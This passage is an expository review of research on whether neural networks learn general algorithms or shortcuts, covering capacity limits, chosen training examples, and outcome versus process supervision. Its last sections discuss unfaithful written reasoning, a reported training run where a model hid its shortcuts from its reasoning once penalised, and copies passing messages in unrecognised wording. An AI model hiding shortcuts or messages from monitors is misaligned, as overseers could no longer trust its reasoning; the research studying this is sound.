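The restriction clearly changed what the network represents. But both methods are correct for a single planet orbiting a sun, so the choice was between two general procedures, not between a general algorithm and heuristics. All the simulated suns also had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations. On the orbits they tested, the network with the longer context predicted more accurately, so a developer choosing by prediction error would have picked that network, which fits ellipses.

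They also knew what context length to try because they already knew Newton's law. Similarly, choosing a two-state limit for an adding machine relies on already knowing the algorithm for addition. Someone who doesn't know the algorithm can't choose the limit this way.

### Shortcuts that take little capacity

A table needs far more capacity than a general algorithm, but a short heuristic can need less. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found examples in tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. A typical question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. In Hi-ToM, a popular dataset, the answer is usually where the beans were when the first person named (here, Nathan) left the room. This rule ignores the other people, yet it gets 99% of the most complicated questions right.

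Zhong and colleagues trained language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, another dataset with shortcuts. When trained directly on the answers, the smaller model got 96.4% of new ExploreToM questions right and the larger one 95.8%. Their accuracy on Hi-ToM fell after this training, from 38.5% to 32.5% for the smaller model and from 43.6% to 34.2% for the larger one. On a dataset without known shortcuts, the same kind of training gave 77.4% for the smaller model and 83.1% for the larger one.

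They think simple heuristics don't take much capacity, so the larger model had no advantage where heuristics were enough. This is a hypothesis, since they compared only two sizes and didn't look for the size at which the shortcut stops working. If they are right, making a model smaller could damage its reasoning well before it removed the shortcut.

### Limits that exclude the algorithm

A capacity limit can also be too tight for the general algorithm. An adding machine with one state can't carry. No finite-state machine, however large, can check brackets of two kinds nested to unlimited depth, because it would have to store every open bracket. A transformer with a fixed number of layers may be unable to follow long chains of connections in a graph.

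Jolicoeur-Martineau found such limits by trial and error. Accuracy dropped sharply when the network had to use the same weights to read the puzzle and to write the answer. Keeping one internal state instead of a separate answer and notes reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%. The best restriction also depends on the task. The version that did best at Sudoku, which mixes information between cells in a fixed pattern, solved none of the 30 × 30 mazes in another test. A version that replaces the fixed pattern with attention solved 85.3% of them with fewer than half as many parameters. In Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiments, the more complex solution was usually the one that handled longer lists.

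### Large models with room to spare

Each of these small networks learns a single task, whereas a general language model must store many kinds of facts and skills. Limiting the model's total size therefore puts little pressure on it to compress any one of them. For example, the full table of three-digit sums would take up about 0.04% of a model with 8 billion parameters. A model too small to store that table would be useless for almost everything else.

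Penalising description length could in principle discourage complexity in every part of a model at once, but Abudy and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested this on transformers. Each of their searches used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours. Most of the networks they found under this penalty took fewer than 500 bits to describe, whereas a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes 128 billion bits.

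## Whether choosing the examples works better than adding more

Developers who can't usefully limit a large model's capacity can still change its training data. One pair of equal numbers can do more to distinguish "at least" from "greater than" than trillions of random comparisons, so the choice of examples can matter far more than their number.

### Teaching sets

A *teaching set* is a set of examples chosen so that a particular learner ends up with exactly the right rule. György and colleagues prove that small teaching sets exist for a learner that always returns the maximum-margin rule. If the inputs have d bits, then for any linear rule, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples makes this learner right on every input. For a pair of 50-bit numbers, d is 100, so 202 examples are enough.

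Suppose a learner must judge whether the left of two two-bit numbers is at least as large as the right. It sees that the answer is yes for 0 and 0, 1 and 1, and 2 and 2, but no for 0 and 1, and for 1 and 2. The maximum-margin rule for these five examples correctly gives the first digit of each number twice the weight of the second, so it gets all 16 possible pairs right. All five examples lie as close to the correct boundary as any pair can, and together they fix its position. The same pattern works for 50-bit numbers with 149 examples. The teacher pairs every power of two, and every number one below a power of two, with itself. The teacher also pairs each number one below a power of two with that power.

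The general proof pairs yes examples with no examples, using those nearest the boundary, and takes the difference within each pair. The weights of the maximum-margin rule are a sum of positive multiples of such differences. Carathéodory's theorem implies that d + 1 differences are enough to write the weights this way, and each difference uses two examples.

The five examples could mislead a different learner. The numbers are equal in every yes example and different in every no example, so the rule "yes if the numbers are equal" also fits. No linear rule can express this, but a network with a hidden layer can, and if it learned that rule it would output no for 3 and 0. György and colleagues expect an ordinary multilayer network to do very poorly on such a small teaching set. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and finding the smallest one may not be feasible.

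The teacher also has to know the rule the network should learn in order to choose the examples. That isn't a problem when the task is comparing numbers, but if a teacher can write the rule as a program, there may be little reason to train a network on it.

### Asking for counterexamples

A teacher has less to do if the learner chooses the questions. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied learners that ask questions to identify an unknown set exactly. A *membership query* asks whether a particular item is in the set. An *equivalence query* proposes a description of the whole set, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, an item that the description gets wrong.

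Angluin's example is the set of pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. For a membership query, the learner shows the teacher two hands. For an equivalence query, it might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could reply with a counterexample, such as a pair of twos against a pair of jacks.

A learner that can make both membership and equivalence queries can identify any set that a finite-state machine recognises, in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. A machine that checks binary sums column by column is finite-state, so a learner could identify it exactly from a modest number of queries. Moore showed that membership queries alone aren't enough unless the learner knows a limit on the number of states. Equivalence queries alone are eventually enough, because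 the learner can propose every machine in turn, but Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no efficient method for finite-state machines uses them alone.

Much of the advantage of choosing examples comes from counterexamples. For example, if a lock opens for a single 20-bit code and the teacher only answers yes or no, the learner may need 1,048,575 queries, since each wrong guess rules out only one code. But if the learner proposes that no code opens the lock, and the teacher has to give a counterexample, the only possible counterexample is the code itself. If the learner can only propose single codes, however, the teacher can answer each wrong proposal by pointing out that the proposed code doesn't open the lock, which saves no queries.

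If a learner proposes the ten-rule adder, 99,999,999,999 + 1 would be a suitable counterexample, but it is difficult to find someone who can supply it. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggested checking the proposal on random examples instead. A proposal that is wrong on a fraction ε of random inputs passes q such checks with probability (1 − ε)<sup>q</sup>. The ten-rule adder has about a 64% chance of passing a billion random 20-digit sums. Replacing the teacher with random examples therefore brings back the weakness of a held-out test and guarantees only approximate correctness.

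Even membership queries can be hard to answer outside mathematics. Angluin gives the example of diagnosing tumours, where the learner would have to produce artificial X-ray images with exactly the features it was querying.

Trained opponents like those that beat KataGo can supply counterexamples automatically, although KataGo still had weaknesses after training against them. Angluin's learner for finite-state machines is guaranteed to reach the right machine after a limited number of counterexamples, but nobody has such a guarantee for a network trained by gradient descent.

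### Which points are connected?

A teaching set helps by ruling out wrong rules. Examples can also change what a network learns by affecting which of its parts training strengthens. When they do, leaving some examples out can help.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied this with graphs, which are sets of points, some of them linked. The network receives a table of the links and must predict whether a path connects each pair of points. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs with 20 points, where each possible link had an 8% chance of being present. The networks were almost always right about every pair in new graphs of the same kind, but almost never in graphs made of two separate chains of ten points. They also failed on graphs made of two separate groups of ten points,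 with every point linked to all the others in its group. Adding more layers and changing other training settings did not help.

The size of the sample doesn't explain this failure, even though a billion graphs is a tiny fraction of the more than 10<sup>57</sup> possible ones. To find the cause, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that keeps every layer's results separate. They proved that such a network with L layers can be right about every graph whose *diameter* is at most 3<sup>L</sup>. The diameter is the number of links on the shortest path between the two connected points that are furthest apart.

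For L = 2, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The input lists, for each point, the points at most one link away.
2. The first layer compares these lists. Two points up to two links apart have overlapping lists, so the layer matches them and copies one point's list to the other. Each list now covers three links.
3. The second layer does the same with the longer lists. Lists overlap for points up to six links apart, and copying extends them by another three, so each list covers nine links.

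This is equivalent to taking powers of the table of links. The table, A, has a 1 for each link and for each point paired with itself. An entry of A<sup>9</sup> is positive exactly when its two points are at most nine links apart.

Nine is also the largest diameter two layers can handle. Ye and colleagues proved that if the weights are not negative and the graphs have at least 23 points, every two-layer network of this type gives a wrong answer for some graph of diameter ten. In their experiments, two-layer networks became unreliable beyond nine links and three-layer networks beyond 27, even though the weights could be negative. Standard two-layer transformers had the same limit of nine.

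The ends of a ten-point chain are nine links apart, so the chains that the trained networks got wrong were within the reach of two layers.

### How unreachable examples strengthen a heuristic

Renaming the points in this task should only rename the answers. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer respects this symmetry, each layer's weights split into two parts. One part combines information only between points whose lists overlap, as in the steps above. The other adds up totals over the whole graph without following paths, which amounts to counting each point's links and predicting that two points are connected if both have many. Counting links works well on many random graphs but fails on the two fully linked groups, where every point has nine links but no path leads from one group to the other.

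Whether training strengthens the link-counting part depends on the balance

Σ D (unconnected pairs) − Σ D × (1 − φ) / φ (connected pairs),

where φ is the probability that the network gives to a pair being connected, and D is how much strengthening the link-counting part would raise that pair's score. If the balance is positive, training weakens this part, and if it is negative, training strengthens it.

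Suppose D is 1 for every pair. A connected pair contributes only 0.01 to the second sum if the network gives it a probability of 0.99, but 99 if the network gives it a probability of 0.01. That is as much as 99 unconnected pairs contribute on the other side. Connected pairs within reach soon get high probabilities from the path-following part and then contribute little. But the ends of a chain of eleven points are ten links apart, so the path-following part of a two-layer network never connects them. Only link-counting can raise their score, and every such pair strengthens link-counting.

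The theorem that link-counting disappears assumes that the balance is positive where training ends, so it doesn't establish how often that happens. The more useful result is that, when link-counting is absent, a connected graph beyond the network's reach always pushes training towards link-counting, while an unconnected graph within reach pushes training away from it as long as the penalty is the larger of the two sums.

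This suggests leaving graphs beyond the network's reach out of the training data. Ye and colleagues first tried this on simplified one-layer transformers, which can follow paths of up to three links. When they trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most three, the path-following part accounted for nearly all of the weights. With a limit of four, the networks relied on link-counting again. With a limit of two, they learned to follow paths of two links but failed on paths of three, so the training data also had to include graphs at the edge of the network's reach. A small share of graphs beyond that reach did no harm. The networks still got the separate chains right as long as the path-following part made up more than about 90% of the weights, measured by their squares.

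Choosing the examples also worked for standard two-layer transformers. When trained only on 20-point graphs with a diameter of at most nine, they succeeded on the two separate chains that the earlier networks had failed on, and they did better on the fully linked groups.

This is good evidence that the choice of data can determine whether a network learns a heuristic or a more reliable procedure. But the network still has no general algorithm for connectivity, because it can't recognise a path of ten links. It is like the k-rule adder in this respect, except that its users know where it will fail. Adding layers raises the limit quickly, to 27 links with three layers and more than 1.5 million with thirteen, but some graphs will always have longer paths.

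A network that can write down intermediate results doesn't have this limit, because it can follow a path one link at a time. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two-layer transformers can learn a complete search procedure this way and apply it to new graphs. Their result also depends on carefully chosen data, and the training examples include every step of the search.

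### Rewarding only the final answer

A network may not need to be shown every step if its training includes enough easy cases. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied *outcome supervision*, which trains a network only on whether its final answer is right. Their task has two separate chains of n points. The network receives the links in any order and a starting point, and it has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write any number of points, but it stops when it writes the last point of either chain, and it gets a reward if that point is the right one.

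The efficient method is to step forward along the chain until it ends. But a network can also earn almost the full reward by wandering back and forth, as long as it rarely jumps to the other chain. Both methods give the same final answers, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

Ran-Milo and colleagues measure how many easy cases the training data contain by their *simplicity mass*, the probability that the starting point is at most s steps from the end of its chain. If n is 10 and all nine possible starting points are equally likely, the simplicity mass for s = 2 is 2/9. They prove two results for a one-layer transformer that begins with a slight preference for stepping forward:

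- If a fixed share of the examples start within a fixed number of steps of the end, the network learns to step forward with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, from any starting point. The training time this requires grows at most with the square of n.
- If no example starts within some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the network's behaviour hardly changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with n.

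A long, unreliable walk provides little information about which steps were good. Suppose that at each step the network moves forward 90% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Starting two steps from the correct end, it avoids jumping 81% of the time and is right 90.5% of the time overall. Reducing its jumps from 10% to 9% raises this to 91.4%, a difference detectable in training. Starting 200 steps away, it is right almost exactly half the time, and the same improvement raises its chance of a reward by about three in a billion.

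The proof of the positive result also requires training data without cases of intermediate difficulty, but experiments suggest this requirement doesn't matter. The result covers only a very simple network and task, so Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained larger language models. Each problem was a system of equations defining some variables in terms of others, and its difficulty depended on how much reasoning the answer required. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. The table gives accuracy on new problems at the highest difficulty.

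| Starting model | Difficulty in training | Difficulty in test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
| Model trained on easier worked solutions | 20 only | 20 | 43.2% |
| Model trained on easier worked solutions | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.8% |
| Model trained on easier worked solutions | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.7% |

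The models that never saw the hardest problems in this training did much better on them than the models that saw only those problems. Variety alone doesn't explain this, because easy problems still helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. But training only on very easy problems failed.

They also examined how the model solved problems in which the variables formed a single chain. In 98 of 100 correct solutions, the model traced the chain back from the variable in question and then calculated the values forwards. Another language model classified the solutions, and the sample left out wrong answers, so this doesn't show that the model always works this way. An accuracy of 96.2% is also well short of exact learning.

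In both studies, networks did best with a range of examples that included easy ones. Examples too hard for the graph networks to solve strengthened a heuristic, while very hard examples gave the chain-following network almost no training signal.

### When nobody knows the rule

These methods require different amounts of knowledge. To build a teaching set, a developer has to know the rule itself and understand the learner well. To restrict graphs by diameter, a developer has to know how far the network can reach and measure the shortest paths in every training graph, which already involves working out which points are connected. For outcome supervision with easy cases, a developer needs only the right answers and a rough ranking by difficulty, so this method is the easiest to apply elsewhere.

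An insurer could train a network first on claims that involve one clause of a policy and then on claims that involve several. But easy cases alone may not be enough, since BERT's training included plenty of easy logic problems and it still learned to rely on heuristics. BERT had to answer without writing out its steps, which Ran-Milo and colleagues' models could do.

The number of clauses may also be a poor guide to how difficult a claim is for a network, and nobody has a formula like 3<sup>L</sup> for insurance claims. A developer could instead measure how often the network already gets each kind of claim right, but a high score might come from a heuristic. If nearly all the burst-pipe claims in the training data were valid, a network could score well by approving every one, and those claims would look easy.

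György and colleagues add that developers can choose only part of a language model's training data, because the model also has to learn language from ordinary text. The model may learn heuristics from that text before it is trained on any carefully chosen examples.

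## Whether supervising the steps secures the algorithm

Developers can also use *process supervision*, which means training a network on the intermediate steps as well as, or instead of, the final answer. The steps can distinguish methods that always give the same answers. Levesque's Books B and D give the same sum for every pair of numbers. But for 127 + 197, a person following Book B first writes 4, and a person following Book D first writes 24.

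Supervising the steps can also settle which function a learner computes after far fewer examples. In schoolbook addition, each column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible cases. Suppose a learner sees every carry written down, and what it writes for a column can depend only on that column's digits and carry. Its behaviour in those 200 cases then determines its answer to every sum of any length. On average, it takes about 60 worked sums of random 20-digit numbers to see all 200 cases. A learner that sees only the answers needs at least about 1.1 billion such sums to reliably tell carrying from the ten-rule adder.

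Much of this saving comes from the learner's limited input. A learner that also receives the other columns might become a ten-rule adder, which would write the same carries in nearly all random sums.

### What an observer can identify

Papazov and Flammarion compare a learner to a student watching a teacher at a blackboard. The student sees what the teacher writes and where the chalk moves, but not what the teacher is thinking. They call such a record a *policy-trajectory observation*. For a Turing machine, the record lists the symbol read, the symbol written and the movement at each step, but not the machine's internal state.

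A single learner can identify every computable function in the limit from records of a Turing machine's steps, which Gold's theorem rules out for answers alone. A Turing machine is a finite-state machine with an unlimited tape, and the records contain everything the finite-state machine reads and does. The learner can therefore list all finite-state machines in order of size and output the first one that reproduces every record so far. A finite-state machine responds to each symbol at once, so checking a candidate against a record of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 steps, and the learner never has to wait for a program that may not halt.

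This search is far too slow to use. Papazov and Flammarion also prove that, for any learner, no formula that a computer can evaluate can work out from every Turing machine's description a total length of records that is enough to identify the machine, even if a helpful teacher chooses the inputs. This is true even among machines whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the input. The theorem is about the combined length of the records rather than their number, so a modest number of very long records might still be enough.

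### Learning to add from 25 worked sums

Papazov and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find the right machine without that search. Their network is a small controller that moves around a grid of cells. At each step it reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there, and moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stops. The grid grows as needed, so the network does not have to store long numbers itself.

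The controller's internal state is a list of numbers, 11 of them for binary addition. Each step updates it by

new state = A(x) × old state,

where x is the symbol the controller has just read and A(x) is a matrix that training adjusts. Two more matrices for each symbol turn the old state into scores for the possible symbols to write and the possible moves, and the controller takes the highest score of each kind. The whole network has 891 parameters.

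A hand-written expert with 11 states supplies the training records. To add 3 + 1, it starts with 11+1 in the top row and works as follows:

1. It finds the plus sign and puts a marker in the row below, under the last digit of the left number.
2. It goes to the last digit of the right number, erases it, and returns along the lower row to the marker. Its internal state now stores the 1 it has to add.
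3. It moves up and reads 1. Since 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, it writes 0 and moves left with a carry.
4. It reads another 1, writes 0 and moves left again.
5. It reads a blank, writes 1 and moves down. The top row now contains 100+.
6. It moves the marker, finds no more digits to add, and erases the plus sign and the marker.

The sum takes 29 steps. For the first addition, the record contains only "read 1, wrote 0, moved left". On its first step the expert also read a 1, but wrote 1 and moved right. The learner has to infer from the earlier steps that the expert was in different states on these two steps.

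After training on short numbers, some controllers worked at the longest lengths that Papazov and colleagues tested:

| Task | Training records | Longest number in training | Longest number tested | Training schedules that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
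| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

To pass, a controller had to get every step right for ten random pairs of numbers and for every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. The repeated-digit pairs included sums like those the Neural GPU had failed on. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of ones takes 50,070,010 steps. The controllers for all nine binary addition schedules passed on random 5,000-digit numbers, so testing only random pairs would have missed four failures.

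Two standard kinds of recurrent network also learned binary addition and multiplication from the same number of records, so the result does not depend on this particular controller. Longer training didn't always help. One addition controller solved all random 5,000-digit sums after 200,000 updates, failed on much shorter sums after 300,000, and passed both kinds of test after 400,000.

### The same records from a faulty machine

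These records still don't identify the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues constructed a machine with 14 states that takes the same actions as the expert whenever the left number has at most three digits. It counts those digits as it passes them and stops if it reaches a fourth. Given 1111 + 1, it stops after four steps without producing the sum. Even records of all 196 pairs of binary numbers with up to three digits, including those with leading zeros, would fit both machines.

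The successful controllers therefore work partly because of how training selects among the machines that fit the data. A controller with only 11 internal numbers may be too small to implement the faulty machine, so Papazov and colleagues also looked at controllers with 22 or 33, which are large enough. Five of the six configurations they trained still handled 5,000-digit sums. This is good evidence that training can favour a general algorithm, at least when the network is small, applies the same matrices at every step and learns from worked steps. Papazov and colleagues don't yet know why training favours such an algorithm or how reliably it does so.

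### A controller that runs other programs

Besides a controller for addition, the same method produced one that can carry out any algorithm. The grid contains a Turing machine's instruction table, with the machine's input below it. The controller looks up each instruction, carries it out and returns to the table. Three movable bookmarks let it jump between the table and the input.

Papazov and colleagues trained this 4,335-parameter controller on 75 records from five programs with inputs of at most five symbols. They then tested it on inputs of up to 500 symbols with those five programs and five new ones, including programs that reverse or copy a string. It made no mistakes on any of the ten, and the longest run took more than 15 million steps. The amount of training mattered here too, since similar controllers trained with half as many updates reached 500 symbols on only eight or nine of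 the ten programs.

The new programs are an important test because nobody retrained the controller for them. It had to follow the instructions on the grid, and shortcuts suited to the five training programs would probably have failed.

### From a trained network to a proof

Success at 5,000 digits doesn't establish that a controller works at 5,001. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of controllers, how long the test inputs must be to reveal any difference between them. Two controllers could simulate the same program for one step per input symbol, and take different final actions only if the program halts within those steps. An algorithm that computed a sufficient test length for every such pair could therefore be used to determine whether any program halts, which is impossible.

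They therefore looked inside the trained controllers and extracted a discrete machine from each:

1. Run the controller on sample inputs and record its internal state at every step.
2. Group together states that lie within a small distance of each other, and treat each group as one state of the discrete machine.
3. Check that each group always leads to the same action when the controller reads the same symbol. If the next states fall into different groups, merge those groups.
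4. If any group still leads to conflicting actions, halve the distance and start again.

For binary addition, this gave a machine with 22 states, twice as many as the expert has. The proof matches these states to 27 phases of the expert's work, such as passing on a carry or returning to the marker. Fifty checks show that the two machines take the same action in each phase and then move to matching phases, so by induction they take the same actions for numbers of any length. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote this proof and seven others, which together cover binary and decimal addition, binary and decimal multiplication, and the controller that runs other programs.

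These proofs are about the extracted machines, and the neural network could still behave differently from its machine in a run that nobody sampled. The guarantee therefore applies to the network only under a further assumption. For machines obtained by grouping states, the assumption is that no valid run, however long, would change the result of the extraction. The result stayed the same from the fourth of 100 sample runs onwards for binary addition, but was still changing after more than 1,800 of 2,000 runs for decimal multiplication. A long stretch without changes is evidence for the assumption but doesn't prove it.

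Papazov and colleagues also trained controllers whose internal state is a list of probabilities, one for each discrete state. Here the network behaves exactly like its extracted machine if

ε + 2ρ < μ.

Ideally the list would always have a 1 for the correct state and 0 for the others. ε is the largest total difference between the list and this ideal at any step, ρ is the largest rounding error in any score, and μ is the smallest lead that the right action ever has over another. If μ is at least 0.9 and ρ is at most 0.01, the network will choose the right action as long as ε stays below 0.88. Further training brought the probabilities in the matrices to within about a ten-millionth of 0 or 1. This alone doesn't prove that ε stays small, because small deviations might add up over millions of steps. Anyone who needs certainty could run the extracted machine instead of the network.

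### An earlier method with more detailed records

Almost a decade earlier, researchers had proved a learned addition procedure correct. They used a neural programmer-interpreter, a type of network that Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2015. As Papazov and colleagues explain, this network chooses at each step which subprogram to call from a library. Its training records label every call and return.

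In 2017, Cai, Shin and Song trained such networks on recursive programs, in which a subprogram can call itself on a smaller part of the problem. The network's memory resets with each call, so each subprogram handles only finitely many situations. By checking them all, they proved that the network follows the right procedure for addition, and for several ways of sorting, on inputs of any length. Their addition network learned from 200 records with numbers of up to three digits.

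Labels for calls and returns reveal much of the program's structure. The newer controllers learn from actions alone, which is closer to what a student can see on a blackboard. In both cases, though, someone had already written a correct program to produce the records.

### Grading a language model's reasoning

Language models can write out their steps in words, and people can judge those steps even when nobody has a program for the whole task. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that developers should build AI systems out of steps that people can understand and check. Training on outcomes requires a measure of success, and a system may learn to score well on that measure without doing what people wanted. The outcome of a long-term decision may also come too late to train on.

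In the same year, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on school maths problems. The rates of wrong final answers were similar, but models trained only on outcomes made more mistakes in their reasoning. Wrong reasoning can easily lead to a right answer. For example, adding the number of bags to the number of apples in each bag gives the correct total for two bags of two apples, but gives five instead of six for three bags of two.

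In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained models to grade solutions to harder maths problems, then had each grader choose the best of 500 attempts at a problem. The training labels came from one of three sources: a large grading model's judgement of every step, the same model's judgement of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Graders trained on step labels chose better solutions than the other two kinds, whether they had learned from one solution per problem or 200. Graders trained on final-answer checks did worst, and Lightman and colleagues note that these checks accept solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

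Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested whether a model had learned a general algorithm. They do show that correct answers are weak evidence of correct reasoning, and that labels on the steps can help to identify correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

### When worked steps save data

Recent theory helps explain when steps are worth collecting. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) study a fixed rule that reads the text so far and adds one symbol. The rule is applied T times, and the last symbol is the answer. The learner sees either all T symbols or only the last one.

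If the learner sees all the intermediate steps, the number of examples it needs for a given error rate doesn't depend on T, the number of steps. This requires the set of candidate rules to have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. If the learner sees only the answers, the number of examples can grow at almost any rate from zero to proportional to T, depending on the candidate rules. For some sets of rules, 200-step problems need about ten times as many examples as 20-step problems, and for others they need no more. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) gives a reduction in examples of order n/log n for a chain of n steps, which is a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps, ignoring constant factors.

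Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model could write many different worked solutions to a problem. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the comparison to random steps. Its main example is a simple rule that sets the probability of the next symbol from a weighted sum of the last d symbols. For chains of d<sup>2</sup> steps, the number of examples a learner needs is roughly proportional to d if it sees the steps, and to d<sup>2</sup> if it sees only the answers. With d = 100, the difference is about a hundredfold, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors.

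The difference in computing time can be much larger. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that an efficient method can learn these rules from complete chains, but that no efficient method can learn them from answers alone if a well-known problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. In that problem, the learner sees random strings of bits, each labeled by whether a hidden selection of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. With 20 bits, there are about a million possible selections. If the learner could also watch someone go through the bits and update a running total, it could see which bits change the total.

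These theorems are about average error on inputs like those in training, with chains of the same length. A learner could have low average error and still drop a carry that passes through unusually many digits.

### When outcomes are enough

Final outcomes can also contain more information about the steps than they seem to. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers a learner that sees every step of many attempts but gets only one total score per attempt. The learner looks for step scores that add up as closely as possible to each attempt's total.

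Suppose every attempt has two steps. The first is a or b, the second is c or d, and the totals are as follows:

| First step | Second step | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| a | c | 1.0 |
| a | d | 0.7 |
| b | c | 0.5 |
| b | d | 0.2 |

Changing c to d always lowers the score by 0.3, and changing a to b always lowers it by 0.5. The learner can therefore tell that c is a better step than d and that a is better than b, though nobody has graded either a or c.

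Jia and colleagues prove that learning from totals needs at most polynomially more data than learning from a score for every step. Their bound on the error is proportional to

√(H<sup>3</sup> × C / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, and C measures how well the data cover the behaviour that the learner is evaluating. If that behaviour takes some step ten times as often as the attempts in the data do, C is at least 10. By this bound, doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many attempts, so a polynomial difference may still be expensive.

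The result is surprising because C compares single steps rather than whole attempts. Suppose the data contain random choices between two options at each of 20 steps, while the new behaviour always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, each choice is twice as common in the new behaviour as in the data, so C is 2, but the complete sequence is about a million times as common.

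For a language model, this advantage may largely disappear. If the situation at each step is the entire text so far, two different texts never lead to the same situation. The last step then identifies the whole attempt, and C is about a million in this example too. Outcomes can still be enough if many different texts amount to the same situation, such as the same unsolved equation. Rewards for final answers can also teach a step-by-step method if training includes enough easy problems, as Ran-Milo and colleagues found.

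### Heuristics within a step

Worked steps replace one hard problem with many easier ones, but a network may still use heuristics for each of them. This is harmless if each step has few possible inputs. A network that adds single digits with range rules and last-digit rules is as good as one that looks up the sums, provided it gets all 200 combinations of digits and carry right.

It's a bigger problem if a step becomes harder as the input grows. To add two long numbers written as text, a transformer has to find the next pair of digits at every step, and a method that finds the right pair in 20-digit numbers may fail in longer ones. The controllers trained on arithmetic only ever move to a neighbouring cell, which probably explains part of the difference between them and transformers. Papazov and colleagues report that worked steps and special number formats have typically let transformers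 do arithmetic on numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, but accuracy falls quickly beyond that. In one case, a transformer trained on numbers of up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right.

For other tasks, nobody can list all the possible cases of a step. An insurer could train a network to find the relevant clause, decide whether it applies, and calculate the payout. The calculation might be exact, but deciding whether a burst pipe counts as flood damage is a single step with unlimited possible inputs, and the network could make that decision with the same heuristics as before.

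### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

A model's written steps may also differ from the computation that produces its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added two numbers by carrying the 1, but it had combined an estimate of the sum with a rule for last digits. If a model can find the answer without its written steps, training it to write better steps may not change how it finds the answer.

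The controllers on the grid, by contrast, have to use what they have written there, because an internal state of 11 numbers is far too small to store two 5,000-digit numbers reliably. Similarly, a two-layer transformer of the kind Ye and colleagues studied can't reliably follow a path of more than nine links internally. If it could follow longer paths by writing down each point, its computation would have to use those written points. Written steps are therefore better evidence on problems too long for the network to solve without them.

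Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such tests. Suppose one model reaches its answers through its written reasoning and another doesn't, but both respond in the same way to every change the researchers try. No method based only on those responses can tell them apart. The argument about finite datasets therefore applies to these tests too.

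Methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning are also unreliable. Mohammad and colleagues tested several on 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight families of models. They scored each method by how often it ranked a faithful example above an unfaithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Every existing method scored at least 0.15 lower when the subject, model or language changed, and one fell from 0.77 to 0.48 in a new language. More than 80% of the inconsistency in the methods' results came from random variation between repeated runs. Their own method, which reads a model's internal states, was more consistent but gave no result in 51% of cases. Combining four runs of a simpler method worked about as well.

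Rewarding or penalising the written steps may make this problem worse. Google described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

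This doesn't count against every kind of process supervision. Papazov and colleagues trained their controllers on correct actions, and each action changed the grid that the controller had to use next. By contrast, penalising a language model's written reasoning can teach the model to leave something out of the text while still acting on it. Developers might prevent this by giving each step to a fresh copy of the model that sees only the written result of the previous step. The final answer would then have to depend on what the copies wrote. However, a copy could still use a heuristic for its own step, or pass on information in wording that people don't recognise as a message.
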